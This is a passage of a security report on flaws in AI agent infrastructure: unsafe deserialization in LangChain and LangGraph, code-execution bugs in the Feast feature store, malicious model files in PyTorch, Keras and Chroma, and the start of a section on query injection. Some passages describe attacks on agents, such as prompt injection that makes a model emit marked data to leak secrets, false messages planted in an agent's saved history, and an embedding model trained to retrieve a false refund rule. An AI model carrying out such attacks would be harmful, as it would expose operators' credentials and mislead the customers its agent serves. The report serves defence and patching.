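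Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* adds that an attacker could exploit the flaw through prompt injection, by getting a language model to include the marked data in its response. The attack could reveal secrets such as passwords held in the program's settings, and might let the attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3. LangChain fixed it by wrapping any user data that contains the marker, so that it comes back as plain data, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664*.

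A list of approved types doesn't solve the problem if the list is too long. In CVE-2026-44843, disclosed in May 2026, some of LangChain's older functions would rebuild objects of any type on its approved list, although they needed only a few of those types. An attacker could choose an approved type and the values that went into it, but couldn't create arbitrary Python objects.

OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes how an attacker might use this to plant a false message in an agent's saved conversation, which the model would later read as part of the history. In the kitchen shop, the message could appear to come from the shop's own system and approve a refund. Some approved objects also read passwords or open network connections when a program creates them, which could leak credentials.

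The flaw has a score of 8.2, but it only affects applications that accept structured input such as JSON from an untrusted source, pass it to LangChain without validating it, and use one of the older functions. An application that first converts each customer's message to plain text is unlikely to be vulnerable. The same release also closed a gap that let some malicious data avoid the wrapping LangChain applies when it saves data.

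| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Affected versions | Fixed in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain CVE-2024-5998 | The saved index and records | langchain-community before 0.2.4; langchain before 0.2.9 | 0.2.4; 0.2.9 | GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024), MITRE |
| mem0 CVE-2026-7597 | The saved FAISS data | Up to 1.0.11 | 2.0.0 beta 2 | GitLab's *CVE-2026-7597* (2026) |
| Langflow Desktop CVE-2026-3357 | A login and an uploaded file | 1.6.0 to 1.8.2 | 1.8.3 | IBM |
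| LangGraph CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application saves | langgraph-checkpoint before 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 | GitLab |
| LangGraph CVE-2026-27794 | The cache | langgraph-checkpoint before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 | OSV |
| LangGraph CVE-2026-28277 | The checkpoint store | langgraph before 1.0.10 | 1.0.10, with strict mode on | GCVE |
| LangGraph CVE-2026-48775 | The checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint before 4.1.1 | 4.1.1 | OSV |
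| LangChain CVE-2025-68664 | User data or a model's response | langchain-core before the fixes | 0.3.81, 1.2.5 | SentinelOne |
| LangChain CVE-2026-44843 | Structured input to the application | langchain-core before the fixes | 0.3.85, 1.3.3 | OSV |

### Is an unsafe load the user's mistake?

Many developers would say that most of these are mistakes by people who load files from strangers, rather than flaws in the software, since Python's manual has long warned people to unpickle only data they trust. LangGraph's maintainers make a milder version of this argument about CVE-2026-28277, which they call a "post-exploitation" issue because an attacker who can rewrite checkpoints has usually caused a serious incident already.

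The objection is right about a developer who downloads an index from a stranger and turns on LangChain's dangerous option to open it. LangChain has given a clear warning, and it can't do much more while it keeps using pickle.

That argument is less convincing when the software hides the danger. LlamaIndex, another framework for connecting documents to language models, had a component called JsonPickleSerializer that tried pickle first when it loaded data. A developer could reasonably have expected a component with JSON in its name to be safer than plain pickle. The flaw, CVE-2025-3108, affected versions 0.12.27 to 0.12.40. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-3108* places it in the code that saves a workflow's context, so it too involves agent state. GitLab's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) classes the flaw as "incomplete documentation", but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) also cites a "misleading design" and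 a lack of safeguards.

Shared storage is a bigger problem for the objection, because few people think of a program reading its own cache as opening an untrusted file. DiskCache, a general-purpose Python library that stores results in a folder, uses pickle by default. Tenable's *CVE-2025-69872* (2026) describes how an attacker who can write to the folder could run code when an application reads from it. The flaw affects versions through 5.6.3. Its published severity scores are 9.8 if the attacker can reach the folder over a network without an account, and 7.0 if the attacker needs an account on the machine.

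The scores for LangGraph's cache flaw reflect the same disagreement. OSV lists 6.6, which assumes that the attacker already has high privileges and so suits a cache that only administrators can change. Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from the bug-reporting programme whose researchers found the flaw, gives 8.1, which assumes no privileges but is otherwise based on the same ratings. The higher score better suits OSV's own examples of vulnerable installations, which include a cache server with no login and a cache that other tenants can reach.

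Even when an attacker must break in to get write access, code execution makes the break-in worse. An account that can save checkpoints normally lets the attacker change only an agent's records. If loading a checkpoint runs code, the attacker can also reach the passwords and cloud credentials of the program that loads it, as LangGraph's maintainers acknowledge.

In some of these cases, nobody chose to open a suspicious file. Langflow's file arrived through an ordinary upload, and LangChain's marked data could arrive in a model's response. A warning about untrusted files is little help to a developer whose framework automatically saves and reloads a customer's message.

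### Safer ways to save and load

The most reliable remedy is to use formats that hold only data. A framework can use FAISS to write the numerical index and save the document records as JSON, so loading never involves pickle. The program should then treat the JSON as plain records and not use its contents to choose which objects to build.

mem0 moved in this direction. *漏洞总结*, a Chinese-language summary of its patch, describes a version that prefers JSON when it saves and checks that the loaded records have the expected structure. It can still open old pickle files, but accepts only basic types such as text, numbers and lists. That lets existing users keep their data without leaving the old loader in place.

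Agent state is harder to reduce to plain data, so a short list of permitted types may be the best available choice. LangGraph's strict mode can build this list automatically from the types an agent declares. However, some checkpoint stores don't support the automatic list, in which case LangGraph may skip the check and log a warning. A developer's own loading code can also bypass the check. Operators therefore need to test that strict mode rejects an unlisted type in their installation.

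Signing protects a file between saving and loading. The program computes a short tag from the file's contents and a secret key, stores the tag with the file, and checks it before deserializing the file. An attacker who changes the file can't produce a matching tag without the key, so the key must be kept where people with access to the storage can't read it. But a valid tag shows only that the program saved the file. In CVE-2025-64439, the application could save the attacker's data, and it would have signed that data too.

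An operator who distrusts a saved index can delete it and rebuild it from the original documents. For the kitchen shop, this means embedding the refund policy, help pages and tickets again, which takes time and possibly a fee to the embedding model's provider. Discarding a suspicious cache takes even less time and money. Checkpoints and agent memory often have no other source, so deleting them loses the work. LangGraph's maintainers advise operators to restrict who can write to checkpoint stores, and to replace passwords and keys if they suspect someone has tampered with a store.

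## Feature registries that store executable functions

Some definitions in a feature registry contain functions that a server is supposed to run, so an attacker who can add a definition may be able to run code on every machine that loads it. This is harder to fix than the same risk in a saved index. A program that loads an index needs only the data in it, so a developer can replace pickle with a safer format.

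### How a fraud check gets its numbers

Suppose the kitchen shop has a second agent that checks payments for fraud. When a customer places an order, the agent queries a feature store for the number of transactions that customer has made in the past hour, then passes that number to a fraud model.

The feature registry stores this count's definition, which specifies the table that records the transactions, the column that identifies the customer and how far back to look. A scheduled job reads the definition, counts each customer's transactions and saves the results. When the agent requests a customer's count, the feature server returns the saved number.

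Engineers use the same definition to prepare the model's training data. If the model were trained on hourly counts but given daily counts in production, it would flag ordinary customers as fraudsters. Halo Security's *External risk intelligence* cites this kind of consistency as a reason to use Feast, an open-source feature store.

### Why some definitions contain functions

A job can't calculate every feature in advance. The fraud model might also need the ratio of the current order to the customer's usual spending, which is 5 for a $200 order from someone who averages $40. The order amount isn't available until the customer places the order, so an engineer writes a short Python function to calculate the ratio then. Feast stores the function in the registry, and the feature server runs it when the request arrives.

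Red Hat's *Bug 2511167 (CVE-2026-18948)* (2026) describes how Feast saves these functions with dill, a Python library that extends pickle. Definitions for scheduled jobs and live data streams can also contain functions. Red Hat includes Feast in OpenShift AI, the platform it sells for building and running AI models.

Loading a dill file is as dangerous as loading a pickle file, but a safe loader would solve only part of the problem, because the server then calls the loaded function. Red Hat recommends telling operators that anyone who can write to the registry can run code on the feature server. An operator who thinks of the registry as a catalogue of descriptions could easily give write access to too many people.

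### The flaw in the Kubernetes job

CVE-2025-11157, the first of Feast's code execution flaws to become public, was disclosed in January 2026. It was in a job that computes feature values on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and didn't involve a stored function. The job read its settings from two YAML text files, using a loader that can build arbitrary Python objects. It loaded the files before validating them, and someone who could change them could run commands in the job's container.

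GitLab's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 and lists Feast 0.54.0 as the fixed version. The attacker needs write access to the job's configuration, which rules out most outsiders. However, the job produces the fraud model's input numbers, so an attacker who controlled it could also save false ones.

### A permission check that came too late

CVE-2026-56121, published in June 2026, was a vulnerability in Feast's registry server, which accepts new definitions over the network. An attacker could exploit it without logging in. When someone submitted a definition containing a function, the server deserialized the function before checking whether the sender was allowed to make the change. An attacker's code could therefore run with the privileges of Feast's service account even if the server then rejected the change.

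INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56121* (2026) lists the Feast vulnerability with scores of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3. Feast 0.63.0 fixes it, and OSV's *CVE-2026-56121* (2026) lists all earlier releases as affected. Exploit code is public, according to *Feast*, a page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today.

Operators had little warning that the update was urgent. Feast released 0.63.0 on May 4, seven weeks before the CVE entry appeared. The release notes, *github feast-dev/feast v0.63.0* (2026), list "Fix issue with apply feature view" among more than twenty bug fixes. This is probably the fix for the vulnerability, but its wording doesn't suggest a security problem.

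### Does 0.63.0 fix CVE-2026-18948?

CVE-2026-18948, made public on August 10, 2026, covers two ways for an attacker to run code through stored functions. In one, which resembles the June flaw, the registry server deserialized a submitted function before checking permissions, so any logged-in user could run code on the server, whatever their Feast permissions.

The other is on the feature server. An attacker stores a malicious function in the registry, and the feature server later loads it as part of its normal work. One feature server can serve many projects, so a function stored by one tenant can run on the machine that handles everyone's data. Feast's default configuration at the time didn't require a login, so the attacker didn't need an account.

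MITRE's *CVE-2026-18948* (2026) gives a score of 9.9, which assumes the attacker has a low-privilege account. The default configuration requires no account, which raises the score to 10.0 under the same formula.

Feast 0.63.0 probably doesn't fully fix this flaw. MITRE lists fixed builds of OpenShift AI but no fixed version of Feast. Version 0.63.0 apparently moved the permission check earlier, which would close the hole in the registry server but wouldn't affect a function that the feature server loads later. Its release notes don't mention replacing stored functions. The notes for the next release, *github feast-dev/feast v0.64.0* (2026), mention avoiding "unnecessary" deserialization of functions in one part of the registry, which implies that Feast still deserialized them elsewhere.

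Anyone running Feast outside OpenShift AI should still upgrade, because 0.63.0 closes the June flaw. They should then require a login and deny registry writes by default, which is the workaround MITRE lists. These settings limit who can supply a function, but they don't make the functions safe to load.

Red Hat also proposes a longer-term fix in which Feast would either store each function as readable source code and run it in a restricted environment, or accept only transformations written in Substrait, a standard format for describing operations on data. The second option looks safer because Python is difficult to restrict securely, but it would be less convenient because engineers could no longer write arbitrary functions.

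### Logins, permissions and Feast's other flaws

The missing login has its own CVE entry, with a score of 7.7. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18941* (2026) covers both Feast and its Kubernetes installer, and describes unauthenticated access to the feature server, the registry server and the historical data server.

Feast has since changed its installer so that Kubernetes installations require a login by default, according to the *Authorization Manager* page of its current documentation. But until an administrator defines permissions, every logged-in user has full access, so any employee or tenant with an account can still write to the registry. Feast only logs a warning when no permissions are defined.

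CVE-2026-18942 involves the Python files in which engineers write their definitions. Red Hat (2026) notes that Feast runs all of these files "by design" when it applies the definitions. On Kubernetes, a scheduled job ran them using the same account as the feature server. A malicious tenant could use the job to steal that account's credentials and possibly take over the whole cluster. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18942* (2026) gives the vulnerability a score of only 5.5, partly because an attacker must already have high privileges. It recommends running the job under a separate account with as few permissions as possible.

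Feast also has a critical flaw that involves neither functions nor deserialization. CVE-2026-23537, scored 9.1, affects a feature server endpoint for saving documents. The endpoint restricted where it wrote files, but an attacker could bypass the restriction without logging in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23537* warns that the attacker could overwrite configuration files or startup scripts, and perhaps run code as a result. Red Hat offers no mitigation, so upgrading is the only remedy. *Missing Authorization Affecting feast package, versions [,0.60.0)* (2026), from the security firm Snyk, lists 0.60.0 as the fixed version. Snyk dates the disclosure to March 20, but NVD's *CVE-2026-23537* (2026) dates the official entry to July 1, so a company that relied on NVD alone would have learned of the flaw three months late.

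vuln.today lists three more flaws:

- CVE-2026-92787, scored 9.3, lets an attacker with a forged login token bypass permissions on feature servers that use OpenID Connect, a common login standard. It affects versions through 0.66.0, and the listing names no fixed version.
- CVE-2026-23538, scored 7.5, lets an attacker without a login overload the feature server.
- CVE-2026-55563, scored 8.9, was in the system that Feast's developers use to test proposed code changes, so it didn't affect companies' own installations. Version 0.65.0 fixed it.

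An older entry, from 2025, in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Feast package* describes Feast 0.40.0 as accepting requests from any website, but refers to an "agentscope server". AgentScope is a different project, so part of the description may have been copied from another entry.

### Red Hat OpenShift AI

Companies that use OpenShift AI may be running Feast without having chosen it. Red Hat released updates on August 11, the day after it disclosed the August flaws. *RHSA-2026:53261* covers OpenShift AI 2.25.10, and *RHSA-2026:53263* covers 3.3.6. For version 3.4, MITRE lists two builds as fixing CVE-2026-18948, and the later one is the safer choice.

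Those updates fixed the feature server, but MITRE's entry, last changed on November 19, still lists 14 other OpenShift AI images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) as affected. Six run data pipelines, and eight provide notebooks and other workspaces for data scientists. They don't normally act as feature servers, but Red Hat warns that every program that reads these definitions deserializes the functions without validating them. A notebook could therefore run a malicious function if it loaded the definition from a registry that an attacker had altered. Until Red Hat updates these images, the best protection is to restrict who can write to the registry.

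| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Component | Fixed in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11157 | Write access to configuration files | Kubernetes job | Feast 0.54.0 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-23537 | Network access | Feature server | Feast 0.60.0 | Snyk |
| CVE-2026-56121 | Network access | Registry server | Feast 0.63.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-18941 | Network access | All Feast servers | OpenShift AI 2.25.10, 3.3.6 and a 3.4 build | MITRE |
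| CVE-2026-18942 | Control of a tenant's definition files | Job that applies definitions | OpenShift AI 2.25.10 and a 3.4 build | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-18947 | Network access, or any account if logins are on | Feature server | OpenShift AI 2.25.10 and 3.3.6 | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-18948 | Network access, or an account if logins are on | Feature and registry servers | OpenShift AI 2.25.10, 3.3.6 and a 3.4 build; no Feast version named | MITRE |

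### Wrong numbers in a decision

An attacker can do harm through a feature store without running any code. Suppose a thief has used a stolen card 14 times in the past hour, but the feature server returns a count of 0. The fraud model then gives the payment a low risk score, and the agent approves it. The model has worked correctly and no server has crashed, so the shop may not notice until the cardholder complains.

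An attacker who could run code on the feature server would be able to make it return any number, but there may be easier ways to falsify a result. Someone with permission to edit feature definitions could shorten the period over which Feast counts transactions, and someone who can write to the store of saved values could change one customer's count. Neither attack requires a software flaw if the company has given its accounts too much access.

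The closest match among Feast's published flaws is CVE-2026-18947, in which the feature server could skip its permission check on requests to recompute every feature. Red Hat's *Bug 2511164 (CVE-2026-18947)* (2026) warns that an attacker could overwrite the current values for all tenants, and run up considerable costs for the operator by doing so repeatedly. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18947* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and rates the damage to data integrity as high. However, the attacker can't choose the new values, because Feast recalculates them from its own historical data. The values might end up out of date, but the attack would be poorly suited to hiding a particular thief's transactions.

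That entry describes what an attacker could do, and none of the Feast records describes a real decision that went wrong because of altered values. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-18947 or CVE-2026-18948 when it assessed them on August 11. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because an altered count would be hard to tell from an ordinary data error.

A company can make such changes easier to find by recording the feature values used in each decision and recalculating a sample from the original transactions. A second engineer should review changes to definitions, as many companies already require for program code. For a large refund, the agent could also check the count directly against the payment system.

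### How far agents rely on feature stores

Feast's developers are interested in agents. Feast's *Blog* lists an April 2026 post that promotes feature stores as a source of context and memory for agents, and version 0.64.0 made registry functions available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. Neither shows how many agents use Feast.

Many agents do not need a feature store. The kitchen shop's support agent can answer questions about refunds from documents alone, and would depend on Feast only if it called a fraud model that used it. A company should find out which of its agents' decisions use feature values, directly or through another model, before deciding how urgent these flaws are.

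Feast's long list of flaws doesn't show that it is less secure than other feature stores. Red Hat received reports of four of them within about an hour on August 4, which suggests a systematic review. Related software has had serious flaws too. Unity Catalog is an open catalogue for data and AI models, not a feature store, but it also controls access to shared data. Averlon's *CVE-2026-27478* describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 in versions through 0.4.0. It let an attacker impersonate any user because the server didn't check whether a login token came from a trusted identity provider.

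## Model files that carry code

A model file can contain code as well as the numbers that make up the model's weights, so loading it can run someone else's program. The kitchen shop's software firm keeps model files on its own servers. If any of them contain code, the firm's machines might run it before the model processes its first message.

### How loading a model runs code

The weight format itself may be unsafe. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, so a malicious weight file can run code just as a malicious saved index can. The attacker doesn't need a bug in PyTorch.

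Loaders often have a restricted mode that is supposed to rebuild the weights and refuse anything else. If the restriction has a gap, a file can run code even when the engineer has chosen this mode. The gap is a flaw in the loader, and its developers can fix it with an update.

Some models come with program files that the loader is designed to run. Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for sharing models, has a software library that contains the code for common model designs. An unusual design needs its own Python files, which its creators put in the model's repository. The library runs those files only if the caller turns on an option called "trust remote code". In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, a report from the AI security firm HiddenLayer, Tonglet (2026) warns that when this option is on, whoever controls the repository controls what runs on any machine that loads the model.

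Training a model to give harmful results is a different attack from hiding code in its file. For example, an attacker could train an embedding model to place a false refund rule close to every complaint about broken goods. The file would contain only valid numbers, so a check for malicious code would find nothing wrong. The firm would have to test which passages the model retrieves to find the problem. Such tests are a poor way to find malicious code, which can run once during loading and leave the model's output unchanged.

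### Chroma loaded the model before checking the login

Each collection in Chroma, the open-source vector database, has a setting that names its embedding model, because a model that suits technical manuals may work less well for short questions in several languages. A client can choose the model when it creates a collection, and Chroma's Python server then downloads that model from Hugging Face and loads it.

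CVE-2026-45829 combines two mistakes in this process. First, the server let the client name any model on the hub and turn on "trust remote code" for it. The server checked that each setting was a simple value, such as a number or true/false, but not what the setting would do. Second, it loaded the model before checking the client's credentials. An attacker without a login could therefore make the server download and run code from their own repository before it rejected the request.

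Feast's registry server had the same fault in its order of checks, though it loaded a stored function instead of a model. In both systems, a request could do damage even if it was rejected. Tonglet notes that the attack on Chroma looks like a failed request from the outside, so operators can't assume that a failed request in their logs was harmless. Chroma's built-in documentation page also labels the endpoint as requiring a login, which would have reassured anyone who checked.

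The attacker's code runs with the server's access, so if the software firm kept every shop's tickets on one Chroma server, a single request could expose them all.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the same score, marked as preliminary. The attacker turns on "trust remote code" in the request, but Red Hat's description lists the option as a condition for the attack, so an operator could mistake it for a server setting and assume that leaving it off prevents the attack.

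The flaw affects the Python server from version 1.0.0 onward. Chroma's Rust server isn't vulnerable. Chroma's standard start command runs the Rust server, as do the container images it has published on Docker Hub since version 1.0.0. Tonglet advises operators to switch to the Rust server or to let only trusted clients connect to the Python server. Blocking only the vulnerable endpoint is risky because an older version of Chroma's API, which operators can't disable, has the same flaw.

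A firewall rule that blocks outgoing connections to Hugging Face would also prevent the database server from downloading the attacker's model from there. Such a server rarely needs to contact a public model hub, but a company that relies on Chroma to fetch its embedding models would have to supply them another way.

### What the 73% figure counts

Tonglet searched for Chroma servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that 73% of those exposed were running version 1.0.0 or later. News reports soon presented this figure as the share of servers that were vulnerable. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments are affected, and Orca Security describes the same share as running vulnerable versions.

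The figure doesn't support that claim, because versions 1.0.0 and later include both the vulnerable Python server and the safe Rust one. Chroma's own Docker packages have used Rust in all those versions, so many of the exposed servers may be safe, and the 73% is best read as an upper limit. It also leaves out private servers, which an attacker already inside a company's network could reach.

Version numbers are even less informative when another product includes Chroma. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* covers a separate flaw that lets logged-in users bypass tenant isolation. Red Hat's AI products contain a vulnerable version of Chroma, but they don't run its Python server as their default interface, and one of them uses Chroma only as a library. A scanner that checks only the version would still flag them.

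An operator therefore needs to find out which of Chroma's two servers, if either, is running.

### Reports that got no answer

An independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo told Chroma about the flaw in November 2025 and received no reply, according to SecurityWeek. HiddenLayer's attempts to reach Chroma also failed. Tonglet wrote to Chroma's security contact on February 17, 2026, tried other addresses a week later, and in March went through IT-ISAC, a group in which technology companies share security information. HiddenLayer sent a last round of messages in April, some of them on social media.

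HiddenLayer published its findings on May 18, 90 days after its first report. Security researchers commonly use a 90-day deadline to give a maker time to prepare a fix without leaving users unaware of the danger indefinitely. Publishing before a fix helps attackers, but Azraelxuemo had found the flaw months earlier, so others could have found it too. Operators could also protect themselves by changing servers or restricting access.

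Chroma released version 1.5.9 on May 5, too late for Tonglet's report, which describes the flaw as unpatched in 1.5.8. Orca wasn't sure whether the new version fixed the flaw. GitLab's entry lists 1.5.9 as vulnerable, with no solution available.

Version 1.5.9 was still the newest release on October 25, according to PyPI's *Chroma*, the database's page in the main public catalogue of Python packages. The page also notes that Chroma usually publishes new versions on Mondays. Snyk's *chromadb* lists ten releases between February 9 and May 5, then none for more than five months. It lists two critical and three high-severity flaws in 1.5.9, the same numbers as in the first of those ten releases.

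When Chroma publishes its next version, operators should check that the release notes mention the fix. GitLab's range of affected versions ends at 1.5.9, apparently because that was the newest release when GitLab wrote the entry. A scanner that relies on this range could mark the next release as safe even if Chroma has not fixed the flaw.

Orca had found no confirmed attacks using the flaw when it wrote about it. But attackers have exploited flaws in MLflow, a tool for tracking and storing models, which shows they are interested in this kind of software.

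### Why a login isn't enough

Moving Chroma's credentials check to the right place would alone stop people without an account from exploiting CVE-2026-45829, but a customer with an account could still name a malicious model and have the server run its code.

CVE-2026-45833 affects the function for changing an existing collection. Here the Python server first checks the login and the account's permissions. According to HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026), it then loads the client's chosen model with the same unguarded code. The attacker needs permission to update a collection, which an ordinary application might hold to adjust its own settings.

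Permission to update a collection is a much smaller privilege than permission to run programs on the server. On the software firm's shared installation, someone with one shop's account could take over the machine that stores every shop's tickets.

The severity scores barely reflect the need for an account. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) lists a score of 9.4 under CVSS version 4, while the other flaw's score of 10 comes from version 3.1. If CVE-2026-45833 had the same ratings as the other flaw except that it required a low-privilege account, version 3.1 would give it 9.9. The practical difference is larger than those scores suggest if only a company's staff have accounts, but there may be hardly any difference if the public can get them.

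CVE-2026-45833 also affects older versions than CVE-2026-45829 does. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) lists versions 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 as affected, so an operator who went back to a version before 1.0.0 to escape CVE-2026-45829 could still be exposed. OSV names no fixed version, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting chromadb package, versions [0.4.17,]* (2026) states that there is none.

Tonglet proposes that Chroma move the login check and discard the extra model settings that clients send, which would stop clients from turning on "trust remote code". A stricter design would let clients choose only from models that the operator had approved and stored in advance. Chroma also accepts embeddings that the client has already computed, according to PyPI, so some installations don't need a server that can load models.

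### "Safe" modes that could still run code

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode called "weights only". It still reads pickle files, but it is supposed to rebuild only the few kinds of object that weights require. Because of a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, a malicious file could run code even with this mode on.

Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's own security guidance treated this mode as safe, so a team could have followed the official advice and still been vulnerable. In the report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou notes that people were using this mode because they knew the unrestricted one was dangerous. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix, with a severity score of 9.3.

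That score is based on a network attack that requires no action by the victim, which fits a service that automatically loads its users' models better than it fits an engineer's laptop.

Keras, another library for building neural networks, had a similar vulnerability that didn't involve pickle. Keras can save a model as an archive that includes a JSON description of the model's layers. This description determined which Python functions Keras called, and CVE-2025-1550 let an attacker use it to call harmful ones, even with the "safe mode" setting on.

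The records differ slightly on which Keras versions are affected. Fluid Attacks' *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025) gives 3.9 as the first fixed version, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0. A company running 3.8.0 should treat it as vulnerable. INCIBE gives severity scores of 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 7.3 under version 4.

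Two more failures of Keras's safe mode became public in September 2025, six months after the first. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) describes how Keras ignored safe mode, without an error or a warning, when it loaded an older file format. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) records that a malicious archive could turn safe mode off while Keras was loading it. An operator should therefore run the latest version of Keras rather than stop at 3.9.

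Restricted modes are still worth using because they block the simplest malicious files, and updates can close the gaps that researchers find. But the underlying format or loader can still call functions, so a restricted mode has to block every harmful call. One overlooked case is enough to defeat it, and the person loading the file gets no sign that anything went wrong.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Record |
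|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma CVE-2026-45829 | Network access to the Python server | 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | No release by late October 2026 | GitLab |
| Chroma CVE-2026-45833 | An account that can update a collection | 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 | No release by late October 2026 | OSV |
| PyTorch CVE-2025-32434 | A model file that the victim loads | Up to 2.5.1 | 2.6.0 | Lutra Security |
| Keras CVE-2025-1550 | A model file that the victim loads | From 3.0.0 to before 3.9 | 3.9 | Fluid Attacks, INCIBE |

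These flaws have high severity scores, but the forecast chance of attack is low. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Docker Scout lists about 0.2% for the PyTorch flaw, Fluid Attacks lists about 0.3% for CVE-2025-1550, and Snyk lists about 0.3% for CVE-2026-45833. These estimates can help a security team decide what to fix first, but they cover attacks anywhere in the world and don't account for whether a particular company lets strangers upload models.

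### Malicious models on public hubs

Malicious models turn up on public hubs, but they appear to be rare. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran a detection tool for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The tool extracted code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, traced how data moved through that code, and looked for known malicious patterns.

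The tool found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 13 in every 100,000, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the code gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and some stole passwords saved in web browsers. The tool may have missed others, and the counts don't show how many people downloaded the files.

When malicious files are this rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. A scanner that caught all 91 malicious models in that collection but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and nearly 99% of its warnings would be wrong. An engineer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real warning too.

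*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that analyses a machine-learning library's source code to work out what its models need to do when they load, and then blocks everything else. The system rejected every malicious model in the test set but also refused 20.2% of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate might be acceptable to a bank that uses a few well-known models, but it would frustrate a research group that tries new ones every day.

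Kellas and colleagues also found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Most of those models are presumably harmless, but users have to load them from a format that can run code.

### What each safeguard guarantees

Hugging Face's Safetensors format deals with unsafe weight files most directly. The file begins with a short JSON description of each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers themselves. As with other data-only formats, the file can't specify a function to call, so the loader doesn't have to separate safe calls from harmful ones.

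The safetensors guarantee covers only the weights. It wouldn't have prevented either Chroma attack, because the malicious code was in Python files, which a repository can contain alongside safe weights. The format also can't show whether someone trained the model to misbehave. A company that sees the safetensors label on a model still needs to check whether the model requires "trust remote code".

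File scanners can examine program files as well as weights. Tonglet recommends them because malicious files have recognisable features, though HiddenLayer sells scanning software and so has an interest in the advice. A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing it recognised, and Kellas and colleagues found that existing scanners missed known malicious models. A scanner also has to examine a file before anyone loads it. Chroma's server downloaded models directly from the hub, so a company that scanned only its own collection of approved models would have missed the attack.

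The owner of a repository, or someone who steals the owner's account, can replace its files at any time. A company can guard against such changes by pinning the model, which means recording the identifier of one exact version and always loading that version. The company has to pin the program files as well as the weights, since they can come from separate repositories. Pinning does not protect the company if the version it chose was already malicious.

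Like the tag on a saved index, a digital signature on a model file reveals tampering, and it also identifies the holder of the key that signed the file. Signatures are useful when a model passes through several companies or storage systems before production. A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or competent. The company loading the model has to decide in advance whose signatures it will accept.

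Ordinary software packages have similar records of origin, which PyPI calls provenance. PyPI shows none for Chroma 1.5.9, so users can't check through PyPI how or where its makers built it. But a provenance record would not have alerted operators to the two flaws, since a package with a genuine origin can still be vulnerable. PyPI warns that it does not audit the packages it distributes.

Sandboxing limits what malicious code in a model can reach, but doesn't stop it from running. For example, a company might load an unfamiliar model on a temporary machine that has no network connection and holds no passwords or customer records. The protection depends on how well the machine is isolated. A sandbox that shared the database's folders or credentials would have done little to contain the attacks on Chroma.

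The software firm could combine sandboxing with safetensors if it wanted to use an old pickle model for fraud checks. An engineer would load the model once in the sandbox, save the weights as safetensors and copy only that file to the production server. The firm would then sign the converted file and pin that version. It would still have to test the model's outputs, because malicious code in the original file could have changed the weights during the conversion.

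A model that needs its own Python files is harder to handle because it still needs them after its weights are converted. An engineer can review the files and keep an approved copy, or choose a model that uses standard code. If the firm runs the files in a sandbox instead, the sandboxed program still has to receive customers' messages and return embeddings. Even without access to the database or the internet, malicious code there could return false vectors and change which refund rules the agent finds.

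## Query injection into retrieval databases

An attacker can change which refund rules an agent finds by altering the query that the agent's software sends to the database. This doesn't require running code on a server. It also doesn't require a database password, because the application sends the altered query under its own login.

### From a message to a query

The kitchen shop's agent may send several kinds of query while handling one customer's message about a cracked kettle. The simplest is a similarity search, which sends the database the embedding of that message. Injection through an embedding is hardly possible, because the customer can only influence the numbers in it.

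Most searches also include a metadata filter, which limits the results to entries with certain labels. Each filter pairs keys, which name the labels, with values. Here the key "shop" must have the value "kitchen", and the key "topic" might have the value "refunds". The application normally takes the shop from the login, but the topic could come from a menu on the website or from the language model. A framework then translates the filter into the query language of whichever database the application uses.

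Some agents let the model write the whole query. For a relational database, it writes in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. For a graph database, which stores records and the links between them, it often writes in Cypher. If a graph linked customers to orders and orders to products, a manager could ask in plain English how many people had returned a particular kettle. In LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database*, the model converts such a question into a graph query, the program runs the query, and the model puts the result into words.

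### An order number, pasted in or kept apart

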